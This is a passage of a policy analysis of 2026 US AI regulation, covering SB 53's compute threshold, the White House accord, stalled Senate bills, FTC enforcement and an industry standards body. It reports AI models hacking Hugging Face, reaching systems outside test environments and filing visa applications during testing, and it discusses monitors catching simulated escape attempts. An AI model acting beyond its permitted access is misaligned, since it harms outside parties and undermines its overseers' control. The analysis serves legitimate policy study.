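Whether SB 53 covers such a model depends first on its total training compute, which includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. If Kaplan's figure had left out reinforcement learning, many of these models might still have exceeded the threshold. But *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a clarification on Twitter that the figure includes it. On that reading, most of the Claude models released in 2026 are not "frontier models" under California law.

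A company becomes a frontier developer once it has trained, or begun training, a single model above the threshold. Kaplan's "most" allows for some Anthropic models above it, and a commenter on the same post thinks Claude Mythos and Claude Fable are probably among them. Anthropic's revenue is also far above $500 million, so it is almost certainly a large frontier developer. But most of SB 53's duties apply only to a developer's frontier models.

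| SB 53's rule | Does it apply to a Claude model below 10^26? |
|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No |
| Publish a risk summary at release | No |
| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use | No |
| Report critical safety incidents | Encouraged but not required |
| Don't retaliate against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger | Yes |

The last row differs because the whistleblower section covers "foundation models" of any size. An Anthropic employee who warned the attorney general about a smaller model would have legal protection, even though SB 53 did not require Anthropic to publish a risk assessment of it.

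Some cases are less clear. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 6 × 10^25 operations and adds 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning before release. The total is 8 × 10^25, and the law doesn't apply. If the developer later adds another 3 × 10^25, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and the updated version appears to be covered, although no single stage would have reached the threshold. The definition also doesn't mention the computing that a bigger model uses to generate training data for a smaller one. A developer could argue that this computing doesn't count, and so keep a very capable model under the threshold.

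The commenter guesses that some Claude Opus models, probably versions 4.5 to 4.8, also fell below the threshold. If so, Anthropic published the results for Opus 4.6 even though SB 53 didn't require it to. This was the model for which the company found it hard to rule out that AI could replace an entry-level researcher. The law was supposed to ensure that such disclosure didn't depend on a company's goodwill, but it may not have done so for this model.

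The problem will grow if algorithms keep improving. In Anthropic's earlier example, algorithms become three times as efficient each year. A capability that took 10^26 operations when SB 53 became law would take about 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two. To keep covering models of the same ability, California would have to cut its threshold by two-thirds every year.

### Who can change the number

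No California official can adjust the law's definitions. Legislators removed the attorney general's power to do so, then told the Department of Technology to recommend updates by January 1, 2027, and every year after. The legislature would have to pass a new law each time to adopt them. The state's official listing for these reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, shows the deadlines but no report filed yet.

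The department has to consider whether a developer can tell before training that a model will fall under the law, and whether outsiders can verify this. Training compute works well for developers, but it is harder for outsiders to verify than its supporters hoped. Kaplan noted that public estimates of the compute used for Claude models have typically been too high, so an outsider relying on them might have believed that SB 53 applied to models that were actually exempt.

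Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that rules triggered by a model's characteristics could quickly go out of date, and proposed regulating the large companies that build the most powerful models instead. SB 53's revenue test already does part of this. If the law's duties covered every general-purpose model from a large frontier developer, the state wouldn't need to know how much computing power went into each one. A company below the revenue threshold with an unusually dangerous model would still escape most duties. The legislature acknowledged this gap when it wrote that smaller developers might need further legislation.

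### The incident the law missed

SB 53's rules for reporting accidents to the state didn't cover the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Property damage counts only if it exceeds $1 billion. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also qualify, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour.

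These definitions exclude near misses, which are the most useful evidence when disasters are rare. Aviation regulators learn a lot from aircraft that almost collide. A state that hears only about AI incidents with deaths or enormous losses will get very little early warning. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, told Pho that narrowing the law had been a mistake.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after a breach it asked California in August to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The breach had already forced OpenAI to spend more on containment, so a rule that made its rivals do the same would now cost it less and might even help it. This suggests that an accident can change a developer's position on regulation faster than years of argument, though only one company had the accident.

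California's attorney general doesn't appear to have penalised any company under SB 53. New York's and Illinois' laws had not taken effect by early December 2026, so no court has considered how specific a framework must be or what counts as breaking one.

### Federal attempts to override the states

Developers also have to consider whether these laws will last. In December 2025 President Donald Trump issued an executive order promising a federal standard that would override state AI laws, and the White House released an outline of it in March 2026. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) reports that the administration wants rules that are "minimally burdensome" to AI companies and has named the RAISE Act among the laws it objects to. Two earlier attempts to block state laws failed in Congress. According to the Cato Institute's *States Remain AI Regulatory Leader*, Republican Senator Marsha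 Blackburn opposed one of them because Congress had not passed its own protections for children.

An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so the three laws stand unless Congress or a court displaces them. The usual argument for overriding them is that companies can't follow fifty different sets of rules. That argument is weaker here because New York and Illinois deliberately followed California. It would be stronger if states set different thresholds, which gives each state a reason to let developers choose their own.

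California also prepared for a federal rule. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and the Office of Emergency Services can accept federal incident reporting in place of the state's own if the federal requirements are at least as strict. These provisions make it easier for the federal government to take over regulation without a dispute with the state. But they also give a developer who expects a weaker federal law some reason to do only the minimum in the meantime.

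### California's next proposals

California may soon stop letting developers set all their own thresholds. In November 2026, the governor's office announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Two bills followed in early December. One, the Assure Act, would place outside safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*).

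Attorney General Rob Bonta and Senator Josh Becker introduced the other bill, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving laboratories can devote to recursive self-improvement (AI that improves AI). The Office of Emergency Services would adjust the limits every quarter, and independent verifiers would check monthly safety reports.

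Quarterly adjustment would make an early mistake easy to correct, as Collingridge recommended, whereas only the legislature can change the 10^26 threshold. But a cap set as a share of computing power allows more research as a company grows. Under a 10% cap, a laboratory that doubles its computing power can also double the amount it uses for self-improvement. The state would also need to decide which research counts and which laboratories are moving fastest. Comparing laboratories every quarter would be hard, since METR needed weeks to estimate the pace of Anthropic alone, and the result still depended heavily on the method.

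## The White House accord of September 2026 and the bills that stalled

On September 29, 2026, a Republican senator blocked a bill that would have created a board to write enforceable AI safety standards. The same day, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House under which the companies would check their own models. Several of those leaders had recently called for a slowdown or for new rules, so in effect developers had invited the government to move first and it left the job to them.

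### What developers asked for

In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Such tools would need a way to measure how fast AI research is moving, like the estimate METR later made for Anthropic, and someone would have to set a limit on that speed.

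In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX, backed the call. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes Amodei as the loudest voice for pacing, but many other developers at the White House meeting had made similar calls. According to Puresource News, Altman had also published a detailed framework for regulation.

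A developer can sincerely want a rule and still refuse to follow it alone. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, both developers would gain from a law with a large enough penalty for holding out, but until such a law passes, each does better by holding out. Asking for a law also carries little risk, because the request doesn't commit a developer to a pass mark that its own model might fail.

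### Voluntary testing before the accord

Trump returned to office in January 2025 intending to remove rules. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* reports that he ordered officials to end the Biden administration's measures to regulate advanced models, and that the White House saw a hands-off policy as the best way to win a race with China. That approach began to change after Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because of the model's hacking ability. By May 2026, the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

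The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does the testing. *The Washington-Silicon Valley Accord* (2026), an unsigned blog post, reports that the department reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for CAISI to examine new models before release, mainly for risks involving cyberattacks and biological weapons. The testing is voluntary, so CAISI cannot block a release, although the post calls it a "federal gatekeeper". If CAISI finds that a model gives dangerous help with a weapon, it can tell the developer, which then decides whether to hold the model back.

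Trump signed an executive order on voluntary review on June 2, less than two weeks after postponing a signing ceremony over concerns about a similar policy (O'Brien, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, 2026). The order lets companies submit their most powerful models to the government up to 30 days before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) compares the voluntary review to the mandatory Biden-era requirement that Trump revoked on his first day back in office.

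An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to a Washington Post article republished by Jewish World Review. The amount of time affects what the government can learn. A hacking exercise such as AISI's fits easily into 30 days, since GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success on the hardest exercise took less than six hours. METR's study of research acceleration at Anthropic took eleven weeks, which would fit into 90 days but not 30.

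In early August the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to clear up confusion about how it would treat frontier models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that smaller laboratories were unhappy with the secrecy. Their complaint is about practicality as well as fairness, because if the rulebook contains a pass mark, a company that can't read it can't adopt it, and customers can't ask whether a model has met it.

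### What the accord contains

The White House released the accord as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", while Trump posted it as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The second name follows an executive order he signed the same day to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government use, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The text fills one page, with a second page for signatures.

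*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that companies "should" establish. The last column of the table lists what the accord leaves each company to decide.

| Layer | What the company should have | What it still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitoring of a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks | Which tests to run and which results are acceptable |
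| Internal checks | A team that confirms the controls work as intended and that staff fix problems | What the controls are intended to achieve |
| External audit | An independent auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work | Whom to hire and how much access to give |
| Board oversight | An independent committee of directors that receives the reports and ensures that problems are fixed | What to do if a fix would delay a release |

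Unlike most AI measurements, the accord provides for several judges and a mild consequence, since companies are supposed to fix what the judges find. But it doesn't specify what to measure, how to measure it or what result counts as a pass.

Suppose two companies each stage 1,000 simulated escape attempts to test the software that monitors their models. One monitor catches 990 and the other catches 800. If the first company had set itself a target of 95% and the second 75%, both auditors could truthfully report that the controls work as intended, even though the second monitor misses 20 times as many attempts. Illinois' audits have the same weakness.

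The accord comes closest to a pass mark where it calls on companies to ensure that their models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. Read literally, this allows no such incidents. No test can show that the rate is zero, but outsiders can recognise a violation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, half of the signatories, would already have failed, because they had recently disclosed incidents in which models reached systems outside their test environments.

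### Who wrote it and who signed

The companies' signatories were Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of its money from AI chips rather than models. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Either company could therefore still hold out while the others adopt.

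Stan also cites reports that Zuckerberg pitched the idea at a state dinner for China's leader, Xi Jinping, and then drafted the text. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) gives a similar account based on one unnamed source. If this account is right, a developer wrote the government's main response to a series of safety failures within about a week. Meta had refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, which makes each company define measurable levels of risk, choose a limit and defend it, and the accord requires none of these steps.

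No government agency enforces the accord, and it has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). In October the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The task force's first action came after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, according to Gold (2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). So the government does react to incidents, but it had not told developers in advance how much risk of an incident it would accept.

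The accord leaves room for legislation, with a line that it "may make sense to codify these steps" over time. This could encourage companies to take the steps seriously, but a company that expects its internal standard to become the legal minimum will want one it can easily meet. A company with unusually good controls might prefer a demanding standard, because a strict law would burden its rivals more.

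Even those who welcomed the accord disagreed about how much it settled. Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei stressed that it was only a start (Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Zuckerberg also called it a start. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, considers it in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but one that leaves important questions unanswered.

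### The December deadlines

The signatories added deadlines after meeting the task force on December 3, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

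These dates make the accord more useful for overcoming mutual suspicion. In January each company will be able to ask who its rivals' auditors are, and any company that hasn't hired one will have to explain why. The companies are also moving well ahead of Illinois, where compulsory audits don't begin until 2028. Anthropic may have little new to do, since METR already spends time inside the company.

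The auditors are due to be in place a month before the standards they are supposed to audit. An auditor could help write those standards, but it would then be checking its own advice. There is no deadline for finishing an audit, and IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026) reports that the "key areas" the controls must monitor are still not fully defined. It is much easier for companies to see whether a rival has an auditor than whether that auditor is strict.

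### Warner's bill and Cruz's objection

The Senate bill blocked on the day of the accord went further. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed an AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department that could write binding technical standards and security rules for developers. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), frontier developers would also have to put safety plans in place, give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, and report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was under imminent threat.

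Those reporting deadlines are longer than California's, which are 15 days and 24 hours. The larger difference is the board's power over standards. Warner's bill doesn't set a pass mark, but the board could set one without the companies' consent. California and the EU both let developers of frontier models choose their own thresholds.

Warner asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if any senator objects (Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. He thought the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the patchwork of state laws. He described AI as an economic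 and ideological race with China and warned against legislating hastily.

If Cruz meant that courts should decide what is safe, the courts would need a standard to apply. Without one from Congress or an agency, a court would probably look to industry practice and the developer's own documents, as it might in Europe. His concern about concentrated power is more persuasive. A small board that could set any standard would control a very valuable industry, and companies would have strong reasons to influence its members. A right of appeal could reduce that risk while keeping a written standard.

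### The bipartisan draft

Senators from both parties had been negotiating another bill throughout September. On September 10 they hoped to introduce it as early as the following week (Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). A day later Gold reported disputes about how far it should go, in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026). The draft would have given AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By the morning of September 29 the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). That day Cruz told the Senate he was still working on a bill about catastrophic risk with Republican leader John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

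A duty of care requires a company to take reasonable precautions against harm. It is flexible, but a developer often learns what counted as reasonable only after something goes wrong. The power to block a model would add a serious consequence, but officials would need a way to decide which models are unsafe. Overriding state laws would remove existing disclosure duties, which would be a poor trade if the federal standard took years to write.

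*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that two other senators, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, were pressing for a vote on their own bill. Hawley separately argued in *The Washington Post* for mandatory testing before release. Republican Thom Tillis preferred to start with rules the industry thought it could operate under, which might lead to a certificate like those for quality management. Under that approach, developers would be the first to propose any pass mark.

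The table compares the federal proposals. Amodei's plan, which came in November, is included because it is the most detailed request from a developer.

| Proposal | Main duty or power | Who would set the pass mark? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June executive order | Voluntary government review up to 30 days before release | Nobody | In effect |
| White House accord | Internal controls, audits and board oversight | Each company | Signed; deadlines begin December 31 |
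| Warner's bill | 45 days' access, safety plans, incident reports | The AI Safety Board | Blocked in September |
| Bipartisan Senate draft | Duty of care; power to block unsafe models | Probably officials and courts | Stalled before the election |
| Hawley's testing proposal | Mandatory testing before release | Not settled | No law passed |
| Amodei's plan | Risk assessments, outside tests, power to block training | Probably the government | Proposed in November |

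Warner promised to keep pushing his bill but expected Congress to be away until after the November 3 elections. Brian Schatz, a Democratic co-sponsor, wanted the Senate to take up the issue in the session that followed. None of these bills appears to have become law.

The accord probably made inaction on the legislation easier to defend rather than causing it. When reporters asked about regulation, House Speaker Mike Johnson pointed to the industry's "statement of principles" and didn't commit to a bill. The theory of voluntary action by Maxwell and colleagues might predict that the accord would stop the legislation, but the bipartisan talks had stalled before the White House meeting, and Cruz gave reasons unrelated to the accord.

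### The government's reasons for leaving it to the companies

The administration mainly argues that if safety checks slow American developers but not Chinese ones, the United States could lose its lead without making the world any safer. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president likewise defended working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The government won't adopt a safeguard that slows American developers unless China does the same, which is the position it attributes to developers.

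How much the lead would shrink depends on the rule. Warner argued that the United States can strengthen AI safety without losing the race (PBS News, *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety*, 2026). If his bill delayed every release by the full 45 days, the delays wouldn't accumulate, because the developer could train the next model in the meantime. The developer might also lose less time by giving the board access while it finished its own tests. A rule that stopped training for 45 days per model would shrink the lead much more, because those delays would accumulate.

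Trump also doubted that outsiders could do the job, telling reporters that it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex. Johnson thought technical change had made the proposals in an earlier House report obsolete. Both have a point about the government's limited expertise, but the accord itself requires each company to hire an external auditor. If an auditor can understand a model well enough to check a company's controls, a government could hire similar people and give them the power to refuse a model.

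Schatz questioned whether companies heading for enormous share sales would choose safety over the value of those shares. His doubt gained some support on the day of the meeting, when *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models hacked outside systems. But Altman also announced that OpenAI would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". An outside judge would be useful because investors can see the delay but have no way to check whether a later decision deserves confidence.

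### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

Amodei opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he proposed a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the laboratories. Under the law, the government could block risky training, and developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

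Like the 45 days in Warner's bill, the waiting period of 60 to 90 days would apply equally to dangerous and harmless models. Evaluators could test the model during that time, but they would still need a pass mark to decide what happens at the end. The law would also have to define "much stronger", which would raise the same disputes about benchmarks as Anthropic's research-acceleration threshold.

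The same waiting period would also become more restrictive as AI development speeds up. Suppose a developer produces a much stronger model every 180 days. After the wait, each model could help with research for 90 to 120 days before its successor arrived, or half to two-thirds of the cycle. If the cycle shortened to 120 days, each model could help for only 30 to 60 days, or a quarter to half of the cycle. Supporters might consider this an advantage, since the rule would slow development most when it was moving fastest. But developers would also have more to gain by hiding their use of a new model.

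Axios reported in December that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", which usually means an industry has steered regulation to serve its own interests. The worry is reasonable because compliance costs fall more heavily on small companies. A testing programme that costs $20 million a year would take 0.2% of revenue at a company with $10 billion in sales and 20% at one with $100 million. Anthropic could afford the programme, but a new competitor might not be able to. Established companies also know which tests their own models pass.

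But a law can limit this effect. With a $500 million revenue threshold like California's, the same programme would cost no covered company more than 4% of its revenue. The power to block risky training would first affect the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. Amodei's plan also leaves much of the detail to the government, whereas a company seeking protection from rivals would presumably want a test that suits its own products.

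Sacks's charge also applies to the accord he praised. According to the reports about Zuckerberg, one large developer drafted it. The six signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and smaller laboratories had no equivalent role. A voluntary standard can't legally keep a rival out of the market, so it poses less danger than a law. The danger would grow if Congress later codified what the signatories had written, as the accord suggests it might.

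### How the Federal Trade Commission could enforce promises

Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with people who misuse AI. Duball noticed that he left out the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, which was already investigating Anthropic and OpenAI. In October 2026 CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the FTC had confirmed subpoenas to both companies over possible consumer protection violations. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios later reported that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

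The existing ban on unfair or deceptive practices covers companies' public promises, so the FTC doesn't need a new AI law to act on them. Under its 1983 policy statement, the agency considers a claim, omission or practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important to their decisions. An accord signed in public could provide such a claim, as could a company's statements about how it is carrying out the accord.

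Suppose a signatory announces that an independent auditor has confirmed its controls, and a customer buys its model partly for that reason. If the company never hired an auditor, or knew that the auditor had found the controls inadequate, the FTC would have a fairly simple case. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception. But it can obtain an order, often lasting 20 years, that requires specific conduct and so makes the company's voluntary promise binding. If the company disobeys the order, the FTC can seek penalties.

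The wording of the accord makes other cases harder. A company that promised only to have "robust" controls can argue about what "robust" means, and a promise about the future isn't deceptive just because the company later breaks it. Again, a developer that publishes a specific figure takes a larger legal risk than one that describes its controls vaguely. The FTC's power over unfair practices partly corrects this, because it covers conduct that causes substantial harm to consumers even if the company promised nothing. The agency would still have to show that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid the harm and that benefits didn't outweigh it.

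Anthropic has warned that the FTC investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. An order against Anthropic or OpenAI could include testing requirements, which rivals might then copy to avoid similar treatment. The FTC would then have set an industry standard in response to one company's mistakes, without the public debate that a law would receive.

Private lawsuits could have a similar effect. Duball cites a *Wired* report on a class action over the Hugging Face breach. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI violated a California computer-crime law and is responsible even though its models acted autonomously. If the plaintiffs win, developers will have a stronger reason to prevent such breaches, but they still won't know how low their models' rate of unauthorised attacks must be on a test like AISI's for a court to accept that they were careful enough.

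## The standards body that developers plan to run themselves

A U.S. federal agency that needs a technical test usually has to look first for one that industry has already written. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires agencies to use standards from "voluntary consensus standards bodies" where they can. An agency that writes its own instead must explain to the White House budget office why using the existing standard was unlawful or impractical. Under the budget office's Circular A-119, a standards body qualifies if it is open to interested parties, balances their interests, offers a fair process with a right of appeal, and decides by consensus.

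Under the circular, agencies are free to choose an acceptable level of risk, but should use consensus standards for the test methods that show whether a product meets it. In an ordinary regulated industry, an agency can therefore set the acceptable level of risk while industry supplies the test methods. But Congress has given no agency the authority to set that level for frontier models, so for now both tasks are left to developers.

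### How a committee reaches consensus

The American National Standards Institute accredits standards bodies and gives them model procedures. A standard generally needs a majority of the committee to vote and at least two-thirds of the votes, excluding abstentions, to be in favour. On committees for safety standards, no single interest should normally hold more than a third of the seats.

Suppose a committee on AI testing has four developers, four customers and four evaluators. If all twelve vote and only the developers object, the standard gets 8 of 12 votes, exactly the two-thirds it needs to pass. If one customer abstains, it gets 7 of 11, or 64%, and fails. The developers can't block a standard alone, but they can if one other member abstains.

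A participant who expects to lose the vote can still delay the standard. The committee has to consider and answer each objection, then show the unresolved ones to its members, who may change their votes. The objector can appeal after this process. Any substantial change to the draft also requires a new public comment period, often 45 days. Three such periods would take 135 days, longer than the four months in which METR's time horizon was doubling.

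Participants can also pack a meeting with their own voters. In 1980, makers of steel conduit (the pipe that protects electrical wiring) wanted to keep plastic conduit out of the National Electrical Code, which many American state and local governments adopt into law. They recruited 230 people, including a sales director's wife, to join the association that writes the code and vote at its annual meeting. The proposal to allow plastic conduit lost by 394 votes to 390. A plastics manufacturer sued under antitrust law, and in 1988 the Supreme Court ruled in its favour in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head*.

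The body that AI developers are planning has not published any voting rules. If a few developers make its decisions, it won't meet the circular's definition. An agency could still use the body's tests, but the 1995 Act would give the agency no particular reason to.

### From Hassabis's essay to a body without government oversight

The plan grew out of government limits on two developers' models. In June 2026, the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's strongest models. Anthropic temporarily disabled them and, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established rules. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted, then released it publicly after further talks and testing. Both companies thought the government had overreacted.

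On July 14, Hassabis proposed a standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Industry would provide most of the funding, and the federal government would oversee it. Developers would at first submit models for testing voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", models would have to pass them before deployment in the American market. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger was serious enough. Hassabis told Axios that most of the board should be independent of the industry, and that the body could ideally start work before the end of the year.

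Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the plan. Dario Amodei had already called for something stronger, an agency that could block a release outright. Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, compares it to the Federal Aviation Administration. But the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all wanted outside testing before release and, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), bodies that could set standards, certify compliance and limit access to dangerous models.

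The administration was working on a similar idea. According to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a proposal for an independent regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees American financial markets. Officials circulated a draft executive order, but it had stalled by late August (The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*; Hess (2026), in *US still pinning down AI approach*).

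Accounts differ on why the plan stalled. Mark Zuckerberg raised concerns in a phone call with Donald Trump in mid-August. The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026) reports that Trump made the call, and that Zuckerberg asked for appointees who shared the president's light-touch approach rather than for an end to the plan. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, attributes the delay to public opposition from Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. In early September the White House was still considering two options, both run by industry: a body like the one Hassabis wanted, and voluntary ratings like those the Motion Picture Association gives films (Constantin, 2026, *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*).

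Developers had asked for federal oversight. According to 李's summary, the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

The three companies went ahead, and OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that they were working on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* gave its tentative name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and said the companies would set it up without government oversight. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and as of early December it does not appear to have launched. Meanwhile, all three have signed the White House accord, which gives Meta and Nvidia a forum of their own choosing for developing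 standards.

### What the Authority would set

Under the plan, the Authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, work out how developers should carry out earlier voluntary commitments, and certify auditors. Common reporting rules would be useful even without a pass mark. If the Authority told its members to report every case in which a model left its test environment, including near misses that California's law leaves out, outsiders could start to compare incidents across developers.

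Certifying auditors would also help, but the accord's signatories promised to hire external auditors by December 31, so each company will probably have chosen one before the Authority can certify any.

The working group also hasn't settled whether the Authority should test models itself. The Commerce Department's CAISI already does some testing, but some members think it has too few resources for increasingly complex tests. The group was considering well-known figures as leaders, including former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice, but hadn't approached everyone on its list.

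Membership may be the hardest of these questions. According to 李's summary, Meta and many open-source developers aren't expected to be in the first round of assessments, though the Authority's standards could apply to them later if their models become capable enough. Until then, Meta could gain by holding out while its rivals show restraint.

Hassabis would define a frontier model by its benchmark scores and update the benchmarks regularly. Unlike California's computing threshold, this definition would cover a very capable model even if its developer had trained it with little computing power. But a developer can deliberately lower a benchmark score more easily than it can hide a data centre. Hassabis expects companies to want the frontier label because it would carry prestige. That prestige may attract a start-up looking for investors, but a company that already has customers might prefer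 to skip the tests.

He writes that models would eventually have to pass the assessment, and he lists hacking, biological threats and deception among the things to assess. But his essay also leaves out what result would count as failing and who would decide that the tests had become robust enough to be compulsory. A government with that power can keep waiting for better science, and developers with it can put off their own regulation.

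### Where FINRA gets its force

Hassabis modelled his plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, meaning the industry funds it and helps run it under a government agency's supervision. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) explains how this works and argues for a similar body for AI.

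A brokerage firm has to join FINRA to trade securities for the public. FINRA inspects its more than 3,000 member firms and can fine them, suspend them or permanently bar them from the business. The SEC has to approve FINRA's rules, although minor ones can take effect at once and the SEC can reverse them within 60 days. A firm that loses a disciplinary case can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

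| Source of force | FINRA | Standards Authority, as planned |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for brokerage firms | Undecided; Meta not expected in the first round |
| Penalties | Fines, suspensions and permanent bars | None announced |
| Government approval of rules | Yes, by the SEC | No |
| Appeals | To the SEC, then federal court | None announced |
| Protection from antitrust law | Yes, for conduct the SEC supervises | No special protection |

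Compulsory membership matters most for the contest between developers. A voluntary body might be enough in an assurance game, since each developer can see that the others have joined, but in a prisoner's dilemma a company that fails an expensive test can leave.

Losing a member would also hurt the Authority more than it would hurt FINRA. FINRA's budget is about $1.3 billion, and an average member's departure would barely affect it. If three developers split the Authority's costs equally, any one of them could take away a third of its income by leaving after a bad result, and the people who run the tests would know that.

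FINRA's predecessor began as a voluntary body, so the comparison has some merit. A 1938 law, the Maloney Act, let brokers form an association whose members could refuse trade discounts to non-members, and most firms that needed the discounts joined. Congress didn't make membership compulsory until 1983. AI companies have no such law, so if Google's cloud business refused to serve a developer for not joining the Authority, the developer could sue over an illegal boycott.

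Thomas proposes that Congress create the missing powers. A new agency would supervise an industry body built from the Frontier Model Forum, a group that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded and that most leading developers have since joined. In his example, a developer whose model scores above a threshold on a test of biological risk has to submit further safety tests. If the developer releases the model without finishing them, the industry body can suspend the model and fine the company.

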